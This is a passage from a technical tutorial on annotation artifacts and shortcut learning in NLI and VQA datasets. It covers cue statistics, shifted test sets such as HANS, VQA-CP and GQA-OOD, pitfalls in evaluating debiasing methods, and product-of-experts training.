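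| Neutral | tall, sad, favorite, because, waiting for | Added a detail, a cause or a purpose | "Guy on his dirt bike doing tricks" → "The man is practicing for BMX" |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping | Denied the premise or replaced the activity | "A boy in a large pool" → "Nobody is in a pool" |

Hypothesis length is another cue. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be long because they add information. Their median length is 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Entailed hypotheses tend to be short, and 60% have 7 tokens or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. Length predicts the label less well in MultiNLI, possibly because its texts are more varied.

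Many entailed hypotheses may be short because workers deleted words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed SNLI pairs, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, compared with only 0.2% of neutral and contradictory pairs. MultiNLI shows a similar pattern, so shared words are a cue for entailment in both datasets.

### Rank the cues with statistics

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is the score that Si and colleagues used to choose keywords in VQA. For a word and an NLI label, it is:

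PMI(*word*, *label*) = log [ *p*(*word*, *label*) / ( *p*(*word*) · *p*(*label*) ) ].

For an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 hypotheses contain a certain word:

| | Contradiction | Other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the word | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| Without the word | 293 | 607 | 900 |
| Total | 351 | 649 | 1,000 |

The word and the label occur together in 5.8% of the hypotheses. If they were unrelated, the expected share would be 10% × 35.1%, or 3.51%. The ratio of the observed share to the expected share is 1.65, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is the PMI, 0.50.

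The *odds ratio* instead compares hypotheses that contain the word with those that don't. With the word, the odds of contradiction are 58 to 42, or 1.38. Without it, they are 293 to 607, or 0.48. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.86. A value of 1 would mean the word makes no difference. Unlike PMI, the odds ratio stays the same if a researcher samples more contradictions.

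*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports the same odds ratio as the invented table, 2.86, for contradiction in MultiNLI when the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words. The introduction gives this figure for "never" alone, but the detailed results give it for the whole list. The underlying counts differ, since 53% of the hypotheses that match the list are contradictions, compared with 58% in the table.

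Both measures are unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, seems to predict the label perfectly. Gururangan and colleagues add 100 to the raw counts before calculating PMI. If a word occurs five times, always in contradictions, its counts for the three labels become 105, 100 and 100, and its PMI is close to zero. Poliak and colleagues leave out words that occur fewer than five times.

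*Local mutual information* (LMI) instead multiplies the logarithm of *p*(*label* | *word*) / *p*(*label*) by the number of times the word occurs with the label. This can favour common words too strongly. In Román Jaimes's ranking of word pairs for contradiction in SNLI, "in the" scored highest, at 3,269, although only 42% of its 33,127 occurrences were in contradictions. "Nobody is" scored 1,961, even though all 1,784 of its occurrences were in contradictions.

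Román Jaimes therefore multiplies by the logarithm of the count instead. "Nobody is" then ranks first with a score of 8.26, while "in the" would score about 2.2. The new top 15 includes five explicit negations, compared with one in the old list.

### Check whether a model uses the cues

A model may not use the cues that show up in its training dataset's statistics. Gururangan and colleagues looked for evidence that models do use them by splitting the test examples into those that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, DIIN, a strong model of the time that received both sentences, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap is consistent with heavy reliance on cues in the hypothesis, but the second group may also contain examples that are difficult for other reasons.

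Another approach is feature attribution, which calculates how much each word contributed to a prediction. Du and colleagues describe a study in which this method showed that BERT-based models rely on negations and function words in the hypothesis. But a negation can also be part of the correct reasoning, so a high score for "not" does not by itself reveal a shortcut.

Ravuru and Srivastava test for reliance more directly, by removing a cue while keeping the correct label the same. UNMASK also automates the search for cues. For MultiNLI, it works as follows:

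1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code does what its description claims, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty rules. Of 625 proposals, 172 remain after this check and the removal of duplicates.
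3. The program runs every rule on all 5,000 pairs. It looks for links between rules and labels in 70% of the pairs and tests them again on the remaining 30%. A link has to be statistically significant, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, both times.
4. It drops rules that match more than 90% of a label's examples, because these may be part of what the label means. It also drops rules that predict the label correctly less than 35% of the time. It then ranks the rest by odds ratio, coverage and precision, and keeps ten.
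5. For each rule, it collects pairs that contain the cue but have a different label from the one the cue predicts. If the trained model predicts the cue's label more often on these than on pairs without the cue, the rule goes on to the next step.
6. GPT-4o edits pairs so that the rule no longer matches but the correct label stays the same. The code checks that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without being told the intended answer. Failed edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback.
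7. The program compares the trained model's probability for the cue's label before and after the edit. The cue counts as used if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

One edited premise is about Nepal, where both Hindu and Buddhist temples may be pagodas. The original hypothesis denies this "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown".

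The edited pair is still a contradiction, and the negation rule no longer matches it because the rule's list contains "can't" but not "cannot". But the hypothesis still contains a negation, which a model that reacts to negation in general could use. Edits like this one may therefore understate how much the model relies on negation.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the procedure to BERT and RoBERTa, training each three times on MultiNLI. All ten rules passed step 5 for both models. In the table, coverage is the percentage of the label's examples that the rule matches, and the drop is in percentage points.

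| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Coverage | Average drop | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5 | 15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7 | 13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words in the pair | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2 | 11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1 | 11.1 | Both |
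| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4 | 8.6 | Both |
| Any of 21 negation words in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6 | 7.9 | Both |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, but a negative one in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2 | 6.8 | BERT |
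| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, and this was the same in all three training runs. The drops are evidently BERT's, because RoBERTa's drops were below three points for the three cues that only BERT used.

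A high odds ratio did not mean a large effect on the model. The three rules about shared words had the largest drops, although their odds ratios were only slightly above 3. They also match far more examples than most of the other rules, which may have given the model more chances to learn them.

Neither model met the criteria for the cue with the highest odds ratio, but this is weak evidence that they don't use it, because the test had only 27 edited pairs. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as for the 21 negation words, which had 421 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured. They still think the models probably don't use the cue, but the data are also consistent with a real effect.

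The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence that a model does not necessarily use every cue in the data. Both models were trained on MultiNLI and tested on the same edited pairs. For the rule that combines "there", "was", "is" or "are" with "no" or "none", removing the cue clearly changed BERT's predictions but had almost no effect on RoBERTa's. A researcher therefore has to repeat steps 5 to 7 for each model.

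Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on two sets of film reviews. Thirteen rules based on words such as "terrible" and "excellent" had enough examples to test. By the same criteria, BERT used none of them, and the average change was below one point. These words contribute to a review's sentiment, but an edited review keeps the same sentiment overall, so the remaining words may be enough to keep the prediction the same.

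The edits have other weaknesses. When a pair contains several cues, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once, so part of a drop may be due to a different cue. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that, on a strict count, five did not preserve the label. Some edits had softened the sentence, for example by changing "never" to "rarely".

UNMASK can only find cues that can be written as a line of code, which excludes most patterns of topic or style. However, finding the cues and generating the edits for MultiNLI cost only about $10. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, the search also found cues based on shared words, negation and length.

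### Similar cues in fact verification and paraphrase data

Fact verification is structured much like NLI. A model receives a claim and some evidence, and must classify whether the evidence supports the claim. Román Jaimes cites a 2019 study of the FEVER dataset by Schuster and colleagues, which found that phrases such as "did not" in the claim strongly predict that the evidence contradicts it. A model can learn this pattern without using the evidence.

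Paraphrase data can have cues that come from how a program changed the sentences. In FN+, one of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, a program replaced words in sentences with possible paraphrases, and crowd workers judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. For example, changing "That is the way the system works" to "That is the way the framework works" preserves the meaning, but changing it to "That is the road the system works" does not.

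In FN+, bad replacements often produce bad grammar, so grammar predicts the label. Poliak and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that 88% of the hypotheses their model had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed. Few individual words in FN+ strongly predict a label, so ranking words by PMI would probably have missed this cue.

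Choosing which sentences to compare can also create cues. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites Zhang and colleagues, who found this kind of selection bias in six sentence-matching datasets.

### Cues in large language models

As in VQA, a large language model prompted to judge inference may rely on patterns learned in pretraining instead of cues in the dataset. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes two such shortcuts and reports large effects in three major model families.

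The first is *attestation bias*, in which a model relies too heavily on whether it has memorized the hypothesis as true. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" does not follow from "A company opened an office in Paris", but a model with this bias might answer that it does because the hypothesis is true. To measure the bias, the researchers ask the model about the hypothesis alone. This resembles a hypothesis-only baseline but requires no training, so it tests what the model has already memorized. The researchers suspect that memorized facts may also have helped the hypothesis-only models of Poliak and colleagues.

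The second is *relative frequency bias*, which is based on how common the words are. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and specific statements often entail general ones, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can therefore often guess the direction of an entailment by checking which sentence uses the more common word. The crowd workers who replaced "dog" with "animal" also moved from specific to general, but this cue also exists in ordinary text, so changing how workers write hypotheses would not remove it.

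The phrasing of an instruction can also be a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects. They first trained OLMo-2 models on prompts in which each type of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. The models completed over 90% of the facts correctly when the prompt kept its usual structure. They did about as well when antonyms replaced key words, so their answers depended little on what the prompt meant.

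Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they had not trained, using tasks from an existing instruction-tuning collection. One was e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations. They replaced some words in the instructions with synonyms and compared instructions that had the task's usual structure with ones that had a structure from another domain. With the other domain's structure, accuracy fell from 61% to 46% for OLMo-2-7B, and from 84% to 81% for the much larger Llama-4-Maverick.

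Some of that loss may have come from instructions that suited the task less well. But if a model relies on an instruction's structure, neither a hypothesis-only baseline nor word counts from the dataset will reveal it, because the instruction is not part of the sentence pair. To detect this reliance, a researcher has to vary the instruction while keeping the premise and hypothesis the same.

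## How to build a test in which the cue misleads

Finding a cue in a dataset shows what a model could exploit. To measure how much a model depends on the cue, researchers build a shifted test, where relying on it leads to wrong answers. They can divide existing data in a new way (VQA-CP), select existing questions with unusual answers (GQA-OOD), or write new items (HANS). Standard models lost accuracy on all three, but later work showed that a model can also score well on such a test for reasons other than ignoring the cue.

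### Re-split the data

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, made VQA-CP (for "changing priors") out of VQA v1 and v2 without collecting any new questions. They proceeded as follows:

1. Merge the dataset's training and validation splits.
2. Group the questions that have the same opening and the same correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question goes into another group.
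3. Assign each group as a whole to either training or test. While doing so, choose training groups that cover as many of the words in the test groups' openings and answers as possible.
4. Stop when the test set has about a third of the data, and put the remaining groups into training.

Version 2 has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. Because step 3 never divides a group, the usual training answer to a question opening is almost always wrong in the test. In version 1, for example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Unknown words are unlikely to explain a low score, since 99% of the content words in version 2's test questions also occur in its training questions.

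The table shows accuracies in percent. For each column, the models were trained on the matching training split.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CP v2, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening | 32.1 | 8.8 | 19.4 |
| Question-only network | 43.0 | 16.0 | 35.1 |
| Similar network with the image | 51.6 | 19.7 | 34.3 |
| NMN, assembled from modules to suit each question | 51.6 | 27.5 | 38.9 |
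| SAN, which gives more weight to relevant image regions | 52.0 | 25.0 | 38.4 |
| MCB | 59.7 | 36.3 | 41.0 |

Every model lost at least 23 points. On yes/no questions, all of them did worse than a coin toss, so the training priors misled them. The first row would be zero if the people who answered each question had always agreed.

SAN was slightly more accurate than NMN on VQA v2 but less accurate on VQA-CP, so we can't tell from accuracy on an ordinary test set which of two models depends less on the cue.

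### Score the rare answers separately

VQA-CP changes the training data as well as the test data. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) changes only the evaluation, so that models still learn from data with its natural priors. Its benchmark, GQA-OOD, uses GQA, a dataset of questions generated by a program from detailed annotations of real photographs. GQA-OOD uses these annotations to sort the questions into narrow groups by question type and subject, such as questions about the colour of roses.

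Kervadec and colleagues kept only the groups in which some answers are clearly more common than others. They measured this with normalised entropy,

*ē* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log *d*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answer *i* in the group and *d* is the number of different answers. The value is 1 if all answers are equally common and 0 if only one ever occurs. A group stays in the benchmark if its value is below 0.9. Within each group, an answer counts as rare, or part of the "tail", if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer. The others form the "head".

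Suppose that 100 questions ask about the colour of roses, and the answers are "red" 50 times, "pink" 30 times, "white" 12 times and "yellow" 8 times. The normalised entropy is 0.84, so the group stays in. Each answer occurs 25 times on average, so the limit is 30. Only "red" exceeds it, so "red" counts as a common answer and the other three count as rare.

The test set has 1,733 questions with common answers and 1,063 with rare ones. These are some of the results:

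| Model | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the group | 24.1 | 17.8 |
| Question-only network | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| UpDown | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 |

The five models that used the image scored 5 to 8 points lower on rare answers, a much smaller loss than on VQA-CP. One reason is that the definition of "rare" can include a group's second most common answer. As Kervadec and colleagues lowered the limit from 1.2 so that only the rarest answers counted, accuracy fell to about 30 points below the models' overall scores. At a limit of 0.3, LXMERT gave a common answer to 42% of the questions whose correct answer was rare, up from 25% at the original limit.

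To check that the benchmark responds to the cue, two UpDown models were trained on different versions of GQA, one with its priors evened out and one without. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 60.7% and 59.8%. On the rarest answers, the model trained on the uneven data scored 18.3%, while the other scored 24.6%.

Reliance on priors is probably not the only reason models fail on rare answers. Kervadec and colleagues also tested a model that was given the correct list of objects in each picture, so it did not have to recognise them. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. Some of the other models' errors may therefore start with poor vision. For example, a model that cannot make out the colour of a rose may fall back on "red".

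GQA-OOD is more practical than VQA-CP because researchers can measure accuracy on both rare and frequent answers with the same trained model, and because it includes a separate validation set with rare answers. Its main weakness is its language, since the program-generated questions have simple, repetitive grammar and GQA covers only 70% of the answers in VQA v2.

### Write new items from templates

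Selecting existing examples only works if the dataset has enough of them that contradict the cue. In MultiNLI, the training set has 2,158 pairs in which the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis and entails it, but only 261 in which the premise contains all the words and does not entail it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, therefore wrote new pairs. Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three rules of thumb that a model could learn from such data:

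| Heuristic | What the model assumes | Example where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

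For each of three heuristics, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the heuristic gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with different words to produce 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. They used only the labels "entailment" and "non-entailment", because it was often unclear whether a pair was neutral or a contradiction.

They also tried to rule out other explanations for errors. Every noun is a plausible subject or object of the verbs around it, so a model can't solve an item by ruling out implausible events, such as a book reading a student. When an item depends on the constructions a verb can take, such as "believed" followed by a clause, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction.

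They trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on MultiNLI and HANS. On HANS pairs labeled "entailment", all four scored between 93% and 100% for each heuristic. The table shows the models' accuracy on MultiNLI and on the HANS pairs where the heuristic fails. Guessing between the two HANS labels would give 50%.

| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
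| DA, which ignores word order | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM, which reads words in order | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN, which uses a grammatical parse | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

People did not show the same bias towards "entailment". Crowd workers were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs, though they found HANS harder than MultiNLI. Three linguists averaged 97%.

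BERT scored about 100% for each heuristic after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to its training data. Its earlier failure was therefore more likely due to a lack of suitable training examples than to an inability to represent word order.

Training on the templates also spoils HANS as a test, because the model may just learn the templates. To check this, BERT was trained with a few templates left out at a time, then tested on those. When trained without the passive premises that entail their hypothesis, it scored 0% on them, probably because the passives still in its training data were all labelled "non-entailment". It also scored 0% on the non-entailed passives when those were left out instead. BERT was then tested on a different set of high-overlap pairs, which compare two things. Training on the full set of new pairs raised its accuracy on non-entailment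 there from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### How methods can win on VQA-CP by inverting the priors

Researchers reported large gains on VQA-CP for many debiasing methods. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that a method could get such gains without becoming any better at answering questions. They identified three problems.

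The test priors are approximately the reverse of the training priors. If "no" is the usual training answer to questions with a particular opening, the test answer is mostly "yes". A method that pushes a model away from common training answers therefore pushes it towards the correct ones, at least when there are few plausible answers.

VQA-CP has no validation set, which researchers need to choose settings such as the strength of a debiasing penalty or when to stop training. Many used the test set instead, which favours settings that happen to reverse the training set's answer priors, even if nobody intended that.

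The usual check on in-distribution accuracy also fails to reveal the problem. Researchers typically retrained their model on VQA v2, where the paired pictures make "yes" and "no" about equally common. A method that reverses priors has little to reverse there, so it appears harmless.

Teney and colleagues demonstrated all this with deliberately simple methods. The simplest, *inverted random guessing*, counts how often each answer follows each of 65 question openings in training. It then picks an answer at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to those counts. If 90% of the training answers for an opening are "no" and 10% are "yes", it answers "yes" 90% of the time. It uses neither the picture nor the rest of the question.

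Another method trains UpDown normally and then forbids its top-scoring answer. A third, the *random-image penalty*, resembles published methods more closely. It pairs training questions with random pictures and trains UpDown to give the original answer a low score. To measure in-distribution accuracy without retraining, Teney and colleagues set aside 8,000 examples from the VQA-CP training data. "Other" covers all questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number.

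| Method | VQA-CP test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out training data | Retrained on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 64.7 | 59.9 |
| Inverted random guessing | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 27.5 |
| UpDown, top answer forbidden | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 30.9 | 31.8 |
| Random-image penalty, weight 5 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
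| Random-image penalty, weight 12 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

The best scores among the published methods compared were 72.8% on yes/no questions and 31.1% on number questions. Inverted random guessing beat both by more than 10 points.

The last row shows how misleading the overall score can be. The stronger penalty raised UpDown's test accuracy by almost 17 points, above every published score in the comparison. But accuracy on "other" questions, where reversing the priors helps much less, rose by only about 0.3 points. The model also lost 10.5 points on the held-out training data, while retraining on VQA v2 showed a loss of only 2.7.

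The weaker penalty gained two points on "other" questions and reduced in-distribution accuracy by less. Teney and colleagues take this as a sign of a real but small improvement. They recommend that researchers keep using VQA-CP but focus on the "other" questions.

### How random hints helped as much as correct ones

A gain on a shifted test doesn't show why a method works, even if the method has a convincing rationale. The methods HINT and SCR were designed to make VQA models base their answers on the right part of the picture. HINT used maps of where people looked when answering a question, and SCR used people's written explanations. Both penalised a model when its answer depended more on unimportant regions than on important ones, and they improved UpDown by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP v2.

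Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the hints had to be correct. They trained each method with the original hints, with reversed hints that marked the least relevant regions as the most important, and with random hints that either stayed the same throughout training or changed at every pass through the data. The figures are averages over five runs on the VQA-CP v2 test set, where UpDown alone scored 40.1%.

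| Hints | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between the types of hint were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues also found that, whichever two types of hint they compared, the two models were both right or both wrong on at least 89% of the test questions.

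They argue that any of these penalties interferes with learning the training answers and so weakens the priors. With the correct hints, accuracy on the VQA-CP training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9% for HINT and 75.9% for SCR. On VQA v2, where the priors remain useful, validation accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% for both methods.

If that explanation is right, a penalty without hints should work too. In addition to training UpDown normally, Shrestha and colleagues trained it to give every possible answer a score of zero on a fixed 1% of the training examples. The model reached 48.9% accuracy, about the same as the methods that needed human annotations.

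Models trained with correct hints based their correct answers on a relevant image region more often than the other versions did, but only for 30% of those answers with HINT and 20% with SCR.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) partly defends such methods, arguing that many training and test questions concern objects missing from the image features a model receives, so no hint could direct the model to them. Including these questions would hide some of the benefit of correct hints. This is a reason to test visual grounding on better data, but it doesn't change the conclusion from the random-hint results about the gains on VQA-CP.

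### Why HANS scores differ between runs

A different problem with HANS is that the same model can get very different scores. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on the whole test. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, found that published scores for BERT-base with ordinary training ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. Their own reimplementation averaged 69% over 16 runs, but when they used the training code of a widely used software library, the model averaged 54% over three runs.

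The model was the same in both cases, and so was its MultiNLI accuracy, at about 84%. If a paper compared a new method at 69% with a published baseline at 54%, the training code alone could account for the 15-point gain. Bhargava and colleagues also found that longer training improved HANS scores, sometimes with almost no effect on MultiNLI, so a baseline needs as much training as the method being tested.

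Scores on such a test can vary widely by chance alone. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times from the same pretrained model, varying only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong label, they ranged from 5% to 55%. On those that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" paired with "The lawyer visited the doctor", they ranged from 0% to 66%.

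An average over runs can therefore combine models that behave quite differently. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later analyzed the same 100 models and found that those that did relatively well on overlap and those that failed lay in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of good weights with worse ones between them.

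### Why unfamiliar grammar also counts in HANS

A low HANS score can also mean that a model does not understand the constructions in the test. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compared HANS with pairs from MultiNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also appear in the premise. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on the non-entailment pairs in HANS but 93.6% on those from MultiNLI. BERT-base scored 12.9% and 82.5%.

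Joshi and colleagues point out that many HANS items require knowledge of grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as passive sentences and adverbs like "probably". For example, "Probably the artists saw the authors" doesn't entail "The artists saw the authors". To change the label while keeping the word overlap, the designers had to change something else, which a model must also understand.

The MultiNLI pairs may be too easy for the opposite reason. Among the 261 training pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, McCoy and colleagues found 133 with a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care". If the development set is similar, a model could get many of these pairs right by using negation as a cue.

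Unfamiliar grammar doesn't fully explain the HANS results either. RoBERTa-large classified 99.9% of the entailment pairs correctly, so nearly all its errors were in the direction the overlap heuristic predicts. The model may fall back on shared words when it cannot parse the grammar.

### A protocol for shifted tests

These problems suggest a few rules for anyone who wants to evaluate a debiasing method:

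1. **Choose all settings without the shifted test.** Use a separate shifted validation set if there is one, as in GQA-OOD. Otherwise, hold out some of the training data. Such data cannot predict the score on the shifted test, but some researchers have found it good enough for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training.
2. **Train with several random seeds.** Report the spread as well as the average, and give the baseline the same training code, training time and tuning as the new method. For HANS, report each heuristic and label separately.
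3. **Report in-distribution and shifted accuracy for the same trained model.** Retraining on another dataset produces a different model. For VQA, also separate yes/no and number questions from the rest.
4. **Use more than one shifted test.** For VQA, VQA-CE and VQA-VS cover cues that VQA-CP misses, and three debiasing methods that had done well on VQA-CP did not improve accuracy on rare answers when Kervadec and colleagues tried them on GQA-OOD. For NLI, high-overlap pairs from MultiNLI can supplement HANS.

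If a method uses extra information, such as hints about where to look, it also needs a control run with that information scrambled.

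## How to train against a biased model through its predictions

Most debiasing methods for VQA and NLI change the loss rather than the representation. During training, a biased model already captures what the cue predicts, so learning the cue does little to reduce the main model's loss. Product of experts, learned-mixin and RUBi all work this way, and a method built for images would have to outperform them.

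### Product of experts

The simplest method multiplies the two models' probabilities. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, tested it on both tasks. Training works as follows:

1. Train the biased model on the training data and freeze it.
2. For each training example, compute the biased model's probabilities *b* and the main model's probabilities *p*.
3. Combine them as *p̂* = softmax(log *p* + log *b*). This multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1.
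4. Compute the loss, −log *p̂* for the correct label, and use it to update the main model only.
5. Discard the biased model. At test time, the main model predicts alone, using *p*.

Suppose that a hypothesis contains "not", and that the two models give these probabilities:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Main model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
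| Product | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.36 |
| Product, rescaled | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

If the correct label is contradiction, the loss falls from 0.92 for the main model alone to 0.08. If the correct label is neutral, it rises from 1.20 to 3.26.

The size of each update also changes. Training moves a label's score in proportion to the gap between its predicted probability and its target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The upward push on the contradiction score shrinks from 0.60 to 0.08 on the contradiction item, while the downward push on it grows from 0.40 to 0.92 on the neutral item. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the cue points to the wrong label.

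The method also removes the reward for learning the cue. Suppose 90% of training hypotheses with "not" are contradictions and 5% have each of the other two labels, exactly as the biased model predicts. If the main model ignores "not" and gives each label one third, the product already matches these proportions, so learning the cue would increase the loss.

This depends on the biased model having the right level of confidence. The table shows what the main model would learn to predict from "not" alone, if it minimised the loss on these examples:

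| Biased model's probability of contradiction | Main model's probability of contradiction |
|---|---|
| 0.60, too low | 0.75 |
| 0.90, correct | 0.33 |
| 0.99, too high | 0.04 |

The main model learns the cue in reverse when the biased model is overconfident, and still learns part of it when the biased model is underconfident. It is worse if the biased model gives the correct label a probability of zero, because the loss is then infinite. Clark and colleagues found zero probabilities in VQA, so they added a small learned amount to the biased model's probabilities.

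They justify the product with Bayes' rule. Let *x*ᵇ be the part of the input that the biased model uses, *x*⁻ᵇ everything else, and *c* a label. If the two parts are independent once the label is known, then

*p*(*c* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*c* | *x*⁻ᵇ) · *p*(*c* | *x*ᵇ) / *p*(*c*).

The biased model supplies *p*(*c* | *x*ᵇ), the prediction from the cue alone, and training pushes the main model towards *p*(*c* | *x*⁻ᵇ), the prediction without the cue. Clark and colleagues leave out the label frequencies, *p*(*c*), because MultiNLI's labels are about equally common and because, in VQA, they want to remove the effect of common answers anyway.

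The independence assumption can fail. To show this, Clark and colleagues added artificial tokens to MultiNLI hypotheses. In 80% of the examples, the first token indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and the last token was "0". In the other 20%, the first token was random and the last was "1". The biased model received only the first token, but the main model could use the last one to detect when the biased model was unreliable. It learned to cancel the biased model's prediction in those cases, and gave the label indicated by the random token an average probability of 22.5% instead of 33%.

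### Reweighting as a simpler alternative

Reweighting multiplies the main model's ordinary loss for each example by 1 − *b*, where *b* is the biased model's probability for the correct label. The contradiction item above gets a weight of 0.10, and the neutral item gets 0.95.

Reweighting only works if some examples go against the cue. In another artificial dataset, the added token named a wrong label 97% of the time, so it mostly ruled out one of the three labels. The biased model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, which made the weights nearly equal. On a test with random tokens, reweighting scored 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 77.3% for product of experts.

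Despite its title, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* also uses a form of reweighting. Its weights depend on how confident the hypothesis-only model is, regardless of whether it is right. A neutral hypothesis that this model confidently labels a contradiction gets as little weight as a real contradiction, even though training on it could teach the main model not to rely on the cue. The method reduced agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0%, while SNLI accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%.

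### Learned-mixin

Clark and colleagues designed learned-mixin for cases where the biased model is more reliable on some examples than on others. It adds a factor *g*(*x*) that controls the biased model's influence on each example:

*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + *g*(*x*) · log *b*), with *g*(*x*) = log(1 + exp(*w* · *h*)).

Here *h* is the main model's last hidden layer and *w* is a list of weights learned during training. The factor can't be negative, so it can't reverse the biased model's predictions. A value of 1 gives product of experts, and 0 removes the biased model's influence. At test time, the main model runs without the biased model or *g*.

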